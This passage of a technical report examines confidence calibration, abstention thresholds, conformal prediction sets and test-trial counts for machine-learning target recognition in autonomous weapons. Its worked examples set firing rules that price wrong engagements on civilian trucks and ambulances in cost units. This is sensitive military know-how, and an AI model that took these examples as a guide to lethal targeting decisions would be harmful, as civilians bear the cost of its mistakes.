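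The second network also learned only from correct detections. Its covariance therefore describes how far a real vehicle may be from the reported position, not the chance that there is no vehicle. The detector's own score is a poor guide to that chance. With the threshold at the maximum score of 1.0, the detector found 81% of the vehicles, but 3.7% of its detections were false, and the threshold could not be raised further to remove them. The training loss may be partly responsible, because it gave pixels with a target about 7,000 times the weight of empty ones, which pushes scores up.

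*An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (Wright, Nakahira and Moura, 2024) presents a method for calculating how input noise spreads through each layer of a network to its output. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, the actual output variances were within 1% of the method's estimates. With an older method, the actual variances were 38–73% higher than estimated, so a filter using those estimates would have been overconfident. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that large networks remain a challenge, because a covariance matrix grows with the square of the number of values.

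Their calculation starts from a noise level that the engineer supplies. If the engineer enters the camera's clear-weather noise and the weapon then flies into fog, the method will propagate that value correctly, but the Kalman filter will again receive a variance that is too low because the camera is noisier in fog.

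## Abstention thresholds under new conditions

A weapon compares its confidence figure with a threshold, whether the figure comes from one sensor or several. The right threshold depends on how bad an error would be compared with holding fire. Once designers have fixed the threshold, it guarantees the intended error rate only while the confidence figures stay accurate.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

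Suppose that abstaining costs $c_a$, a wrong engagement costs $c_e$ and a right one costs nothing. At a confidence of $p$, acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_e$, so it is cheaper than abstaining when

$$(1-p)\,c_e < c_a, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > 1 - \frac{c_a}{c_e}$$

Chow's rule sets the confidence threshold below which a system should abstain. If an error is 20 times as bad as abstaining, the threshold is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, traces the rule to a 1970 paper by Chow.

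In the earlier example with 1,000 images of vehicles, 5% of the answers at a confidence of 0.95 are wrong in clear weather. Acting on them gives an average loss of 0.05 × 20 = 1 unit per image, the same as abstaining. In fog, 30% are wrong, so the average loss from acting is 6 units per image, six times the loss from abstaining.

Chow's rule in this form treats all errors as equally costly. If firing at an object of class $k$ costs $c_k$, the weapon should fire only when $\sum_k p_k c_k < c_a$. Suppose firing at a civilian truck costs 10 units and firing at an ambulance costs 500. If the probabilities are 0.95 for tank and 0.05 for truck, the expected cost is 0.5, and the weapon should fire. If they are 0.95 for tank, 0.04 for truck and 0.01 for ambulance, the expected cost is 5.4, and the weapon should hold fire. A confidence threshold can't distinguish these cases, because the highest probability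 is 0.95 in both. The fuller rule can, but only if the small probabilities are also accurate, and distinguishing 0.01 from 0.001 requires a very large test.

### Rising risk and collapsing coverage

In fog, the threshold fails because selective risk rises while coverage stays at 60%. A threshold can also fail because confidence drops on almost every input and the weapon rarely acts. Operators will notice a collapse in coverage because they can count how often the system abstains, but they can't measure selective risk without learning what the targets really were.

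Which failure occurs depends on whether the network is calibrated in the new conditions. If it is, its selective risk (the error rate on accepted answers) equals the average of one minus confidence over those answers, so it can't exceed one minus the threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, the network may answer fewer inputs in fog, but its selective risk stays at or below 5%.

*VX-One* (2026) reports an extreme failure of a fixed abstention threshold. It tested network-traffic classifiers on families of attack excluded from their training. The classifiers almost never abstained, and they labelled most of the unknown attacks as harmless. On one dataset, the median confidence was at least 0.999 for five of the seven excluded families. Raising the threshold doesn't help when nearly every answer, right or wrong, has a confidence close to 1.

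Ortiz found a much milder effect. He gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, 300 multiple-choice questions about videos and asked for a confidence with each answer, then repeated the test with only about a third of the video frames. At a fixed threshold of 0.71, coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%, while selective risk barely changed, from 9.4% to 9.3%.

Average confidence fell by only 3.3% when the model lost two thirds of its frames. Ortiz counts this small drop as a failure, but for someone setting a threshold it looks more like a success, because confidence has to follow accuracy, and the error rate over all answered questions rose only from 23.6% to 27.4%. With only 161 accepted answers, though, the true selective risk could be anywhere from about 6% to 15%.

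A second confidence measure, computed from the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters, is more worrying. When Ortiz showed the model only the first half of each video, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but average confidence fell only from 0.871 to 0.861.

### When moving the threshold helps

If risk has risen in new conditions, operators can raise the confidence threshold, but whether that works depends on how well the network's confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones.

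| Confidence | Answers | Right, network A | Right, network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 300 | 291 (97%) | 240 (80%) |
| 0.96 | 300 | 210 (70%) | 261 (87%) |

Both networks are right on 501 of 600 answers, so both have a selective risk of 16.5%. Their expected calibration error (ECE) on these answers is also the same, 0.14. Raising the threshold to 0.98 lowers network A's risk to 3% and halves its coverage, but it raises network B's risk to 20%. Network A is miscalibrated, but it generally gives correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. An engineer with labelled images from the new conditions can therefore fix network A by choosing a new threshold, but no threshold will fix network B.

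Good ranking is necessary for this repair but may not be enough. In the fog example the ranking is sound, but no threshold brings the risk down to 5%, so the weapon should never fire if a wrong shot is considered 20 times as bad as an abstention.

### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve shows every threshold at once. An engineer lowers the threshold step by step and plots selective risk against coverage. Ortiz's test with the full set of frames gives these points:

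| Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 17.3% | 1.9% |
| 0.83 | 63.0% | 9.0% |
| 0.71 | 63.7% | 9.4% |
| 0.54 | 97.3% | 22.6% |
| 0 | 98.7% | 23.6% |

The model mostly output round confidence values such as 0.7 or 0.9, so coverage jumps when the threshold passes a value that many answers share. No threshold gives a risk of 5%.

The area under the curve is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) explains that, for a given network, this area depends only on how confidence ranks the inputs, so halving every confidence score would leave it unchanged. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) cites critics who prefer measures that summarize many thresholds, as this one does, to results at a single threshold. That preference is reasonable for comparing methods, but a weapon operates at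 one threshold, and the area can improve because of changes at coverage levels that nobody would use.

The area also grows when the network simply makes more errors. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, use a normalized version that removes this effect. Write $r$ for the error rate without abstention, $A$ for the measured area and $A^{*}$ for the area under an ideal ranking, which puts every right answer ahead of every wrong one:

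$$\text{normalized area} = \frac{A - A^{*}}{r - A^{*}}, \qquad A^{*} = r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$$

The result is 0 for the ideal ranking and 1 for a random order.

### Abstention under cloud

Lehmann and colleagues tested whether abstention could improve the accuracy of their frozen satellite-image encoders. They measured the excess area, $A - A^{*}$, and the accuracy gained by dropping the tenth of the images with the least confident predictions. The last two columns of the table are estimates based on their averages and the formula above.

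| Condition | Accuracy | Excess area | Normalized area | Largest possible gain from dropping a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.038 | 0.26 | 9.3 points |
| Motion blur, strength 5 | 0.47 | 0.148 | 0.42 | 5.2 points |
| Cloud, strength 3 | 0.34 | 0.187 | 0.51 | 3.8 points |
| Cloud, strength 5 | 0.15 | 0.201 | 0.71 | 1.7 points |

The measured gain from dropping the least confident tenth of the images fell towards zero as corruption grew. With sensor noise, it became slightly negative for three of the Earth-observation encoders, so their remaining answers were slightly worse on average than their full set of answers.

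Lehmann and colleagues conclude that abstention can't compensate for confident errors. The normalized area supports this conclusion, since it moves most of the way from its value for an ideal ranking to its value for a random one. The shrinking gain is weaker evidence, because the heaviest cloud hides nearly the whole scene and almost all the answers are wrong. Dropping a tenth of them would leave most of the errors in place, so even a perfect ranking could add only 1.7 points of accuracy. To reach 95% accuracy under that cloud, a system with a perfect ranking would have to abstain on 84% of the images.

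On average, 9.9% of all test images under corruption had wrong predictions with confidence above 0.9 and encoder outputs that had moved more than the median. The share was about 14% for the Earth-observation encoders and 6% for the general-purpose ones. A fixed threshold of 0.9 would have accepted all of these errors, plus any equally confident errors whose encoder outputs had moved less.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs together

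Confidence can rank a model's answers well within each condition but poorly when conditions are mixed. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained a language model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on an equal mix of familiar questions and questions from another collection. At a confidence of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on familiar questions and 45% of the time on the others. A single threshold therefore rejects too many familiar questions and too few unfamiliar ones. A weapon flying over ground with patches of snow would have the same problem.

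Kamath and colleagues' remedy is a second, small model that predicts whether the first one is right. It uses the first model's five highest probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. They trained it on 1,600 familiar questions and 1,600 from a third collection, so its training data did not include the kind of unfamiliar question used in the test. The table shows each method's coverage at two levels of accuracy.

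| Source of confidence | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 48% | 21% |
| Spread of 30 dropout runs | 25% | 15% |
| Average of 30 dropout runs | 57% | 30% |
| Second model | 56% | 29% |
| Second model with dropout | 60% | 35% |
| Perfect ranking | 75% | 67% |

The average of the dropout runs was useful, but their spread, which is supposed to measure gaps in what the model has learned, was the worst signal. The second model helped most when its training questions resembled the unfamiliar ones in the test. When every test question came from one source, it was barely better than the highest probability.

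Kamath and colleagues calculated these coverages at the best threshold for the test mix, which they found using the correct answers. The figures therefore show that the second model ranks answers better, but not whether a threshold chosen beforehand would have kept its accuracy. For a weapon, the equivalent of passage length might be range, visibility or sensor gain.

### Better scores for ranking

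Heng and Soh start from a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. It implies that the best score for deciding which answers to accept is the ratio

$$s(x) = \frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}$$

where $p_c(x)$ says how common an input like $x$ is among those that the network gets right, and $p_w(x)$ how common it is among those it gets wrong. If confidence equalled the true chance of being right for each single image, it would produce the same ranking as this ratio. Since it usually doesn't, Heng and Soh estimate the ratio from distances. They compare how close an image lies to training images that the network classified correctly and to those that it got wrong.

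On a mix of clean and corrupted photographs in 1,000 classes, softmax confidence from a version of CLIP gave an average selective risk of 15.1%. Using the gap between the two highest logits, which requires no extra computation, lowered the risk to 12.6%, and combining that gap with the distances lowered it to 11.1%. The normalized area fell from 0.33 to 0.17. On product reviews, where the shift came from new data rather than artificial corruption, the best combination lowered the average risk only from 13.9% to 13.6%. These are again measures of ranking, so a user would still need labelled data from the new conditions to choose the threshold.

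The choice of network also matters. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) compared 484 ImageNet classifiers and found that vision transformers, a newer design, did best both on familiar images and when unfamiliar classes appeared. A follow-up with 523 classifiers, *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023), covers only familiar conditions. Neither study shows which design to prefer in fog.

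### Conformal prediction

Kumar, Darabi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Confidence*, use a common form of conformal prediction, the method that returns a set of possible classes instead of a single answer. For each of $n$ labelled calibration images, the engineer computes a score, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true class. A high score means that the network did badly. For an error rate of $\alpha$, the cut-off $\hat{q}$ is the score with rank $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, counted from the lowest and rounded up. The set for a new image $x$ is then

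$$C(x) = \{\,y : -\log p(y \mid x) \le \hat{q}\,\}, \qquad P(y_{\text{true}} \in C(x)) \ge 1-\alpha$$

With 99 calibration images and $\alpha = 0.05$, the cut-off is the 95th lowest score. Suppose this corresponds to a probability of 0.08, so the prediction set includes every class with at least that probability. If an image has probabilities of 0.94 for tank, 0.05 for truck and 0.01 for bus, the set contains only "tank", and the weapon may fire. If the probabilities are 0.85, 0.12 and 0.03, the set contains both "tank" and "truck", and the weapon does not fire.

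The guarantee needs no assumption about the network. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. In fog, high scores become more common, so the ranks are no longer equally likely and the 95% chance is no longer guaranteed.

Even without shift, a weapon that engages only when the set contains one class can be wrong in more than 5% of its engagements, because the 95% guarantee covers all images together. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 images get a set with one class and 400 get a set with two. The guarantee allows 50 sets to miss the true class, and all 50 may be among the 600. The weapon would then be wrong in 8.3% of its engagements.

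Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2021), in *Improving Prediction Confidence in Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, measured how the guarantee fails on images of traffic signs. They set the target error rate at 1.7%, the lowest at which every prediction set contained a single class. The measured error rate was 1.7% on individual images picked at random, but 5.6% on whole videos kept out of training. The random images probably came from the same videos as the training images, so many would have been near copies of them. An army that tests on frames picked at random from its training flights would likewise get an error rate that is too low.

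One remedy is to wait until several frames in a row give the same single class. This lowered the error rate at most settings but delayed the decision. Most errors came from the first frames, when the sign was far away and blurred, so waiting makes sense for a missile closing in on its target. It won't correct an error that stays the same in every frame, such as one caused by camouflage.

### Weighted and online repairs

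Under covariate shift, an engineer can restore the guarantee by applying importance weights to the calibration images. The new image also gets a weight, and the method treats its unknown score as infinitely high. If the new image carries more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the total weight, no finite cut-off satisfies the guarantee, and the prediction set contains every class.

Suppose only two of 600 calibration images show vehicles under camouflage netting, but two thirds of the vehicles in the field are netted. Each netted image then has a weight of 200, and the other 598 have a combined weight of 200. A new netted vehicle adds another 200, a quarter of the new total of 800. Because this share exceeds $\alpha = 0.05$, every netted vehicle gets the full set, and the weapon does not fire. This is the safe response, but like any reweighting, it depends on correct weights and some overlap between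 old and new conditions.

Online methods don't need that overlap. They adjust the error rate after each prediction:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the true class and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the step size. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$, which makes the next sets larger. Whatever the shift, the average error rate over $T$ predictions then stays within $(\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1)+\gamma)/(\gamma T)$ of the target. With a target and a starting value of 0.05 and a step size of 0.05, the margin is two percentage points after 1,000 predictions. After 50 it is 40 points, which is no protection at all. The method also needs the true class of objects on which the weapon held fire.

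Ortiz mentions a newer two-stage method that first removes uncertain inputs and then builds prediction sets for the rest, which addresses the problem of errors concentrating among the accepted cases. He adds that conformal methods control an average and don't guarantee that any particular answer is correct.

### A threshold for each condition

Designers could also store a separate threshold for each condition, such as clear weather or fog. *VX-One* similarly recommends recalibrating on data from each new period. None of the studies here tests this approach on target recognition, but the earlier examples indicate what stored thresholds would require.

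The first requirement is labelled images from every condition. Five kinds of weather, four kinds of ground and three sensor settings make 60 combinations. If each combination needs the 59 error-free images mentioned earlier to support a risk of at most 5%, the total is 3,540 images. The weapon must also recognize which condition it is in, preferably from something other than the network's own output, such as a visibility sensor or the range. For untested conditions, the only defensible entry in the list is to hold fire.

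### Novelty detectors and dual thresholds

A separate novelty detector could enforce that last entry by blocking any image unlike the training data, however confident the classifier is. Lehmann and colleagues consider signals from inside the network, such as distance to the nearest training images, more promising than confidence. It is unclear whether such signals would help their encoders. The outputs of most Earth-observation encoders changed little under cloud, so a detector that uses those outputs might miss the cloud too.

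Suppose a detector blocks 90% of foggy images and 5% of clear ones, and a mission involves equal numbers of each. In the 1,000-image example, the threshold alone gives a selective risk of 17.5% over both conditions. Adding the detector lowers this to 7.4%, because the weapon now acts on few foggy images. But among the foggy images that pass, 30% of answers are still wrong, unless the detector blocks images with wrong answers more often than images with right ones.

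A model can be right about unfamiliar inputs. The question-answering model of Kamath and colleagues answered 40–48% of questions correctly in four of the five unfamiliar collections, so they consider rejecting everything unfamiliar too cautious. In Heng and Soh's test with corrupted photographs, plain distance to the nearest training images gave an average selective risk of 16.7%, worse than softmax confidence. Comparing the distances to correctly and incorrectly classified images lowered it to 12.1%. A novelty detector therefore works better alongside a confidence threshold than in place of one.

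Kumar and colleagues combine conformal prediction sets with a second threshold for abstention. They tested the method on photographs and lidar data with artificial rain, fog, snow and blur. The abstention rate rose from 13.5% to 63.4% as the corruption became heavier. The sets for camera images contained the true class more than 90% of the time, as intended. For lidar, they report only "above 84.5%", so the guarantee appears not to have held there.

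The rise in abstentions is encouraging because it means confidence reacted to the artificial weather. But the second threshold is an ordinary confidence threshold, fixed on calibration data. It applies to the negative logarithm of a class probability, which a system in use can compute only for the class it predicts. Rejecting an answer when this number exceeds $\hat{q}_{\text{abs}}$ is therefore the same as rejecting it when confidence is below $e^{-\hat{q}_{\text{abs}}}$. If a network stays confident in fog, the threshold will not reject its answers.

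Kumar and colleagues choose this threshold to maximize the share of bad answers rejected minus the share of good answers rejected, which ignores how much harm each kind of error does. If accepting a bad answer is 20 times as harmful as rejecting a good one, this threshold minimizes expected harm only when 5% of all answers are bad. The error rate is higher in most new conditions, so the threshold will reject too few bad answers and the weapon will fire too often.

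## What expected calibration error can and cannot show in operational testing

An operational test puts a weapon through realistic missions before an army relies on it. Its planners could judge the weapon's confidence by expected calibration error (ECE), as most studies so far have, but those studies had thousands of labelled images and often found very large differences. An operational test may have only a few hundred trials, and its main purpose is to find out how often the weapon is wrong when its confidence is above one particular threshold.

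### Errors that disappear inside a bin

The ECE of the same set of answers can change with the number of bins. Suppose a network gives 100 answers at a confidence of 0.89, of which 99 are right, and 100 at 0.91, of which 81 are right. With ten equally wide bins, the two groups fall into separate bins, each with a gap of 0.10 between confidence and accuracy, so the ECE is 0.10. With 15 bins, both groups fall into the bin from 0.867 to 0.933, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, so the ECE is zero. In both cases, a weapon that accepts only answers with confidence above 0.9 accepts just the second group, of which 19% are wrong.

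*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives a more extreme example. A model assigns a probability of 0.5 to two equally common cases, one positive and one negative, so its ECE is zero. If its outputs shift to just below 0.5 for the negative case and just above 0.5 for the positive one, the true ECE jumps to almost 0.5. The binned estimate for the new outputs is 0 if the number of bins is odd and about 0.5 if it is even.

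With unlimited data, binning can only lower the measured error, because opposite errors in the same bin cancel. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove this and measure the effect on a recalibrated ImageNet classifier. With 15 bins, its calibration error appeared to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed it was at least twice that. They use root-mean-square calibration error and report similar findings for ECE.

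ECE can also depend on where the bins are placed. According to Nixon et al. (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, networks make most of their predictions with high confidence, so one or two equally wide bins typically account for most of the ECE. They recommend bins that each hold the same number of predictions. However, *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) found no significant difference between the two schemes in its experiments.

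### Small samples make good networks look worse

With few trials, chance adds calibration error that isn't there. The accuracy measured in each bin differs a little from its true value, and ECE counts every difference as positive, so the differences don't average out. For a perfectly calibrated network with all its confidences near $p$, tested on $n$ trials in $M$ bins of equal size, the expected result is roughly

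$$\text{ECE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)\,M}{n}}$$

In a test with 300 trials, 15 bins and confidences near 0.8, even a perfectly calibrated network would have a measured expected calibration error of about 0.07 because of sampling noise. Reducing this to 0.01 would take about 15,000 trials. A network that reports 0.8 but is right only 70% of the time has a true error of 0.10, and would score about 0.12 in the same 300-trial test.

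As this example suggests, the bias is worst for well-calibrated networks. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found this in simulations, and Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, derive it from an approximation of the ECE estimate. In their experiments on photographs, small test sets could make recalibration appear to have made a network worse. An army that runs a few hundred trials of a weapon before a software correction and a few hundred after it could draw the same wrong conclusion.

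Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, measured how large such biases are in practice. They took 176 two-class classifiers for tabular data and generated new labels from known probabilities, so they knew each classifier's true calibration error. The test sets had between 915 and 10,177 cases. Most methods that, like ECE, use the same cases to estimate accuracy and to measure the gap between confidence and accuracy overestimated the error in 69–98% of the tests.

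Their own method splits the data. One part shows at which confidences the network seems overconfident and at which it seems underconfident, and the other part checks the size of the error:

$$\text{estimated error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(c_i - p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the confidence of answer $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The sign $s_i$ is −1 where the model appeared overconfident in the first part of the data and +1 where it appeared underconfident. A wrong sign lowers the estimate, so on average the method underestimates the true error, typically giving 84% of it in the two-class tests. For a safety test, an underestimate is hardly better than an overestimate. But the two types of estimate err in opposite directions, so a tester who computes both gets a rough range for the true error.

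### What the average leaves out

Opposite errors can also cancel across conditions. Suppose a network gives 500 answers in clear weather and 500 in fog, all at a confidence of 0.85. It is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 75% of the time in fog. The ECE is 0.10 in each condition but zero when the answers are pooled. The ECE for a whole test programme may therefore be lower than the ECE for any of its conditions.

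Even an uninformative model can have an ECE of zero. The first section's network was right on 850 of 1,000 images in clear weather. If an engineer replaced every confidence it gave with 0.85, its accuracy would stay the same and its ECE would still be zero. But a weapon with a threshold of 0.9 would never fire, and one with a threshold of 0.8 would always fire and be wrong 15% of the time. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) points out that nobody could detect this change from accuracy and calibration error alone, which are often the main or only figures that papers report.

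ECE is even less informative about a threshold that few answers pass. If the share of accepted answers (the coverage) is $\kappa$, an ECE of $e$ allows a gap between confidence and accuracy of up to $e/\kappa$ among them. Suppose only 20 of 1,000 answers pass a threshold of 0.98, all with a confidence of 0.99, and only ten of those are right. They add just 0.02 × 0.49, or about 0.01, to the ECE, but a weapon using that threshold would be wrong on half the answers it accepted.

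The usual form of ECE also checks only the probability given to the predicted class. Suppose two networks each label the same 1,000 vehicles "tank" with a confidence of 0.95, and 950 are tanks and 50 are ambulances. Both networks have an ECE of zero, even if one gives the remaining 0.05 to "ambulance" and the other gives it to "truck". Using the losses from the previous section (500 units for hitting an ambulance, 10 for a truck), the first network's probabilities imply an expected loss of 25 units per shot, so the weapon holds fire. The second network's probabilities imply a loss of only 0.5 units, so the weapon fires, but the true average loss is 25 units per shot.

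Checking calibration separately for each class can reverse the ranking of two methods. Nixon and colleagues compared two versions of histogram binning, one that pooled all the classes and one that treated each class separately. Histogram binning replaces each confidence with its bin's accuracy on held-out data.

| ImageNet classifier | No correction | Pooled binning | Binning per class |
|---|---|---|---|
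| ECE | 0.067 | 0.015 | 0.083 |
| ECE computed per class | 0.224 | 0.181 | 0.156 |

Pooled binning is by far the best method by ordinary ECE, and binning per class is worse than no correction, but binning per class is the best by the other measure. Each method does well on the measure that resembles it, so a contractor who tunes a system for ECE will get an ECE that makes the system look better calibrated than it is.

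### Calibrated on average, wrong in every group

Errors can also cancel between groups of images that nobody thought to separate, such as the first section's vehicles in the open (99% right) and under netting (75% right), which all had a confidence of 0.95. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, call the resulting loss the grouping loss. It is one of three parts of a proper scoring rule:

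$$\text{expected score} = \text{calibration loss} + \text{grouping loss} + \text{irreducible loss}$$

For the Brier score, the grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities among answers with the same confidence. Scoring each answer as right or wrong gives a grouping loss of (500 × 0.04² + 100 × 0.20²)/600 = 0.008 for these vehicles. The calibration loss is zero, and the irreducible loss is 0.0395 if vehicles within each group are equally difficult.

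Perez-Lebel and colleagues looked for such groups by sorting test images into bins by confidence and using a decision tree to divide each bin according to the network's internal features. They then compared the groups' accuracy on images that were not used to fit the tree. They applied this method to 15 ImageNet classifiers and 30,000 pictures of familiar objects in unfamiliar forms, such as paintings, toys and tattoos. Most of the classifiers had substantial grouping loss. One classifier, ConvNeXt Tiny, was well calibrated on average after isotonic regression, but strongly overconfident on one group of pictures and underconfident on the other.

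The effect also appeared on artificially corrupted photographs, but was small or absent on ordinary ImageNet photographs. If the same is true of military images, good average calibration is least informative in new conditions, which are the reason for testing. The method gives only a lower limit on the grouping loss, and it needs far more images than most military tests will have. Planners with a few hundred trials have to name the important groups in advance, such as vehicles under netting, and count the errors in each.

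### The case for ECE

Despite these faults, ECE is easy to understand, and a plot of the same bins (a reliability diagram) shows the confidence levels at which the gaps occur. *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics* (2022) uses ECE as one of the most widespread and most interpretable measures. Because ECE is so widely used, studies can be roughly compared, though exact comparisons require the same bins and similar sample sizes.

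Even *JUCAL* (2026), which criticizes ECE, accepts that a very high value indicates poor uncertainty estimates. The ECE of satellite-image encoders rose from about 0.04 to 0.40 or more under cloud, an increase too large to be explained by the choice of bins or by chance. In Berta and colleagues' two-class tests, the accuracy of ordinary ECE with equally filled bins was statistically indistinguishable from that of their default method. ECE is therefore a reasonable way to find serious failures, but a low value is weak evidence that a weapon is safe.

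### Other measures

The Brier score detects the trick of giving every answer the same confidence. It also splits into a part due to miscalibration and a remainder. In the first section's fog example, the Brier score rose from 0.110 to 0.283. Miscalibration contributes 0.057 to the new score, only about a third of the rise. The rest of the rise would remain even if an engineer corrected every confidence to match the accuracy in fog.

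Gruber and Buettner recommend the square root of the Brier score because it hardly changes with the size of the test set. It is an upper limit on the calibration error, but it can be far above the actual error. In their version, which does not divide by the number of classes, the network in clear weather scores 0.47 although it is perfectly calibrated. The Brier score is more useful for comparisons. If a correction such as temperature scaling never maps two different sets of probabilities to the same one, the change in the Brier score equals the change in the squared calibration error.

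ECE also treats a gap of 0.05 the same at a confidence of 0.55 as at 0.95, where it doubles the expected error rate. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, propose a measure that gives more weight to confident errors, the calibrated size ratio:

$$\text{CSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,:\,\text{wrong}} \frac{1}{1-p_i}$$

Its expected value is 1 for a calibrated network. A value of 4 means a calibrated network would need about four times as many answers to produce errors like these by chance. The table applies several measures to the first section's example.

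| Measure | Clear weather | Fog | Clear weather, every confidence set to 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.235 | 0 |
| Signed error (average confidence minus accuracy) | 0 | +0.235 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.110 | 0.283 | 0.128 |
| Calibrated size ratio | 1.0 | 4.3 | 1.0 |
| Coverage at a threshold of 0.9 | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Selective risk at a threshold of 0.9 | 5% | 30% | No answers accepted |

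The calibrated size ratio is very sensitive to rare errors. Among 1,000 answers, a single error at a confidence of 0.9999 adds 10 to the ratio but at most 0.001 to the ECE. This sensitivity is useful if the error is real, but one mislabelled image would have the same effect. The ratio can also equal 1 when overconfidence at one confidence level offsets underconfidence at another.

Overconfidence is more dangerous in a weapon than underconfidence, and a signed error distinguishes the two. Like ECE, it has to be computed for each condition, because errors of opposite sign cancel when conditions are pooled. Berta and colleagues avoid some of this cancellation by estimating overconfidence and underconfidence separately. In the example with confidences of 0.89 and 0.91, each would be 0.05.

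Researchers have more recently sought a measure that testers can estimate from limited data and that also limits the harm from acting on the confidence. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that ECE fails the first requirement in many practical cases. Their cutoff calibration error is the largest net gap between confidence and accuracy over any range of confidences, weighted by the share of answers in that range. In the same example, that range contains only the answers at 0.91, and the result is 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, with no bins to choose. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) argues that the measure's guarantee is too narrow because it covers only decisions that move in one direction as the probability rises. This restriction matters little for a weapon that simply fires above a threshold.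 *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes another measure, rankECE, and claims that it meets both requirements.

Any of these figures needs a confidence interval. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) constructs one for a squared form of ECE, but its guarantee is for large samples and depends on how the number of bins grows with the number of trials. An interval for selective risk at the operating threshold is much simpler to compute, because selective risk is a proportion. Three errors among 60 accepted answers give a selective risk of 5%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 14%. Selective risk also directly measures how often accepted answers are wrong, though only for that threshold and that mix of conditions.

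### How many trials

If the true error rate is $r$, the chance of $n$ independent trials without an error is $(1-r)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below $r$, a tester needs enough error-free trials to push that chance down to 5%:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)}$$

Showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1% takes 299 trials with no errors. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. At the 1% level, a plan that allows one error needs 473 trials, and one that allows two needs 628. Planners have to set the number of trials and allowed errors before testing starts, because a tester who keeps going until 299 trials in a row succeed will eventually pass almost any weapon.

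Only answers above the threshold count as trials when measuring selective risk. At 60% coverage, getting 299 such answers takes about 500 vehicles. If fog cuts coverage to 20%, it takes about 1,500.

Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% takes 299 accepted answers with no errors, so showing it separately for twelve conditions takes 12 × 299 = 3,588. If 299 answers are spread evenly over the twelve conditions, each gets about 25. Even if none of those 25 is wrong, the error rate in that condition could still be as high as 11% at the same confidence level. The pooled result supports the claim of an error rate below 1% only for the mix of conditions in the test.

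Tests that allow no errors also often reject good weapons. A weapon with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without an error. At 0.1% the chance is 74%, but the chance of passing in all twelve conditions is only about 3%. Plans that allow a few errors reject fewer good weapons but require more trials.

### Why video frames are not independent trials

A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 299 frames in ten seconds. They show the same vehicle at nearly the same angle in the same light, so a network that mistakes it in one frame will probably do so in the next. If $m$ frames come from each pass over a target, and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors within a pass, $n$ frames are worth about

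$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent trials. With 30 passes of 100 frames each and a correlation of 0.9, the 3,000 frames are worth about 33 trials. If none contains an error, a tester who treats the frames as independent will report an error rate below 0.1%, while 33 trials support only a limit of about 9%.

Separate passes may not be independent either. Ten passes over the same truck provide little evidence about other trucks, and all flights on one foggy morning are affected by the same fog. A sound plan varies the vehicle, its position, the day and the ground, and counts each new combination as one trial. The extra frames are still useful for studying how confidence changes as the weapon approaches.

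### What simulation can add

Simulated trials cost less than live ones, so they can cover far more combinations of weather, range and ground. If confident errors cluster in a few of these combinations, planners can run more live trials under those conditions. They still need some live trials under other conditions, because the simulated results may be wrong about where confident errors are most common.

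Showing an error rate below 1% still takes 299 live trials, even after a hundred thousand simulated runs without a mistake, because the simulator has its own error.

Simulation can make an estimate of a higher error rate more precise if testers repeat each live trial in the simulator. Suppose 100,000 simulated runs give an error rate of 5%. In 300 live trials and their simulated copies, the network is wrong only in reality four times and only in simulation twice. The corrected estimate is

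$$5\% + \frac{4-2}{300} = 5.7\%$$

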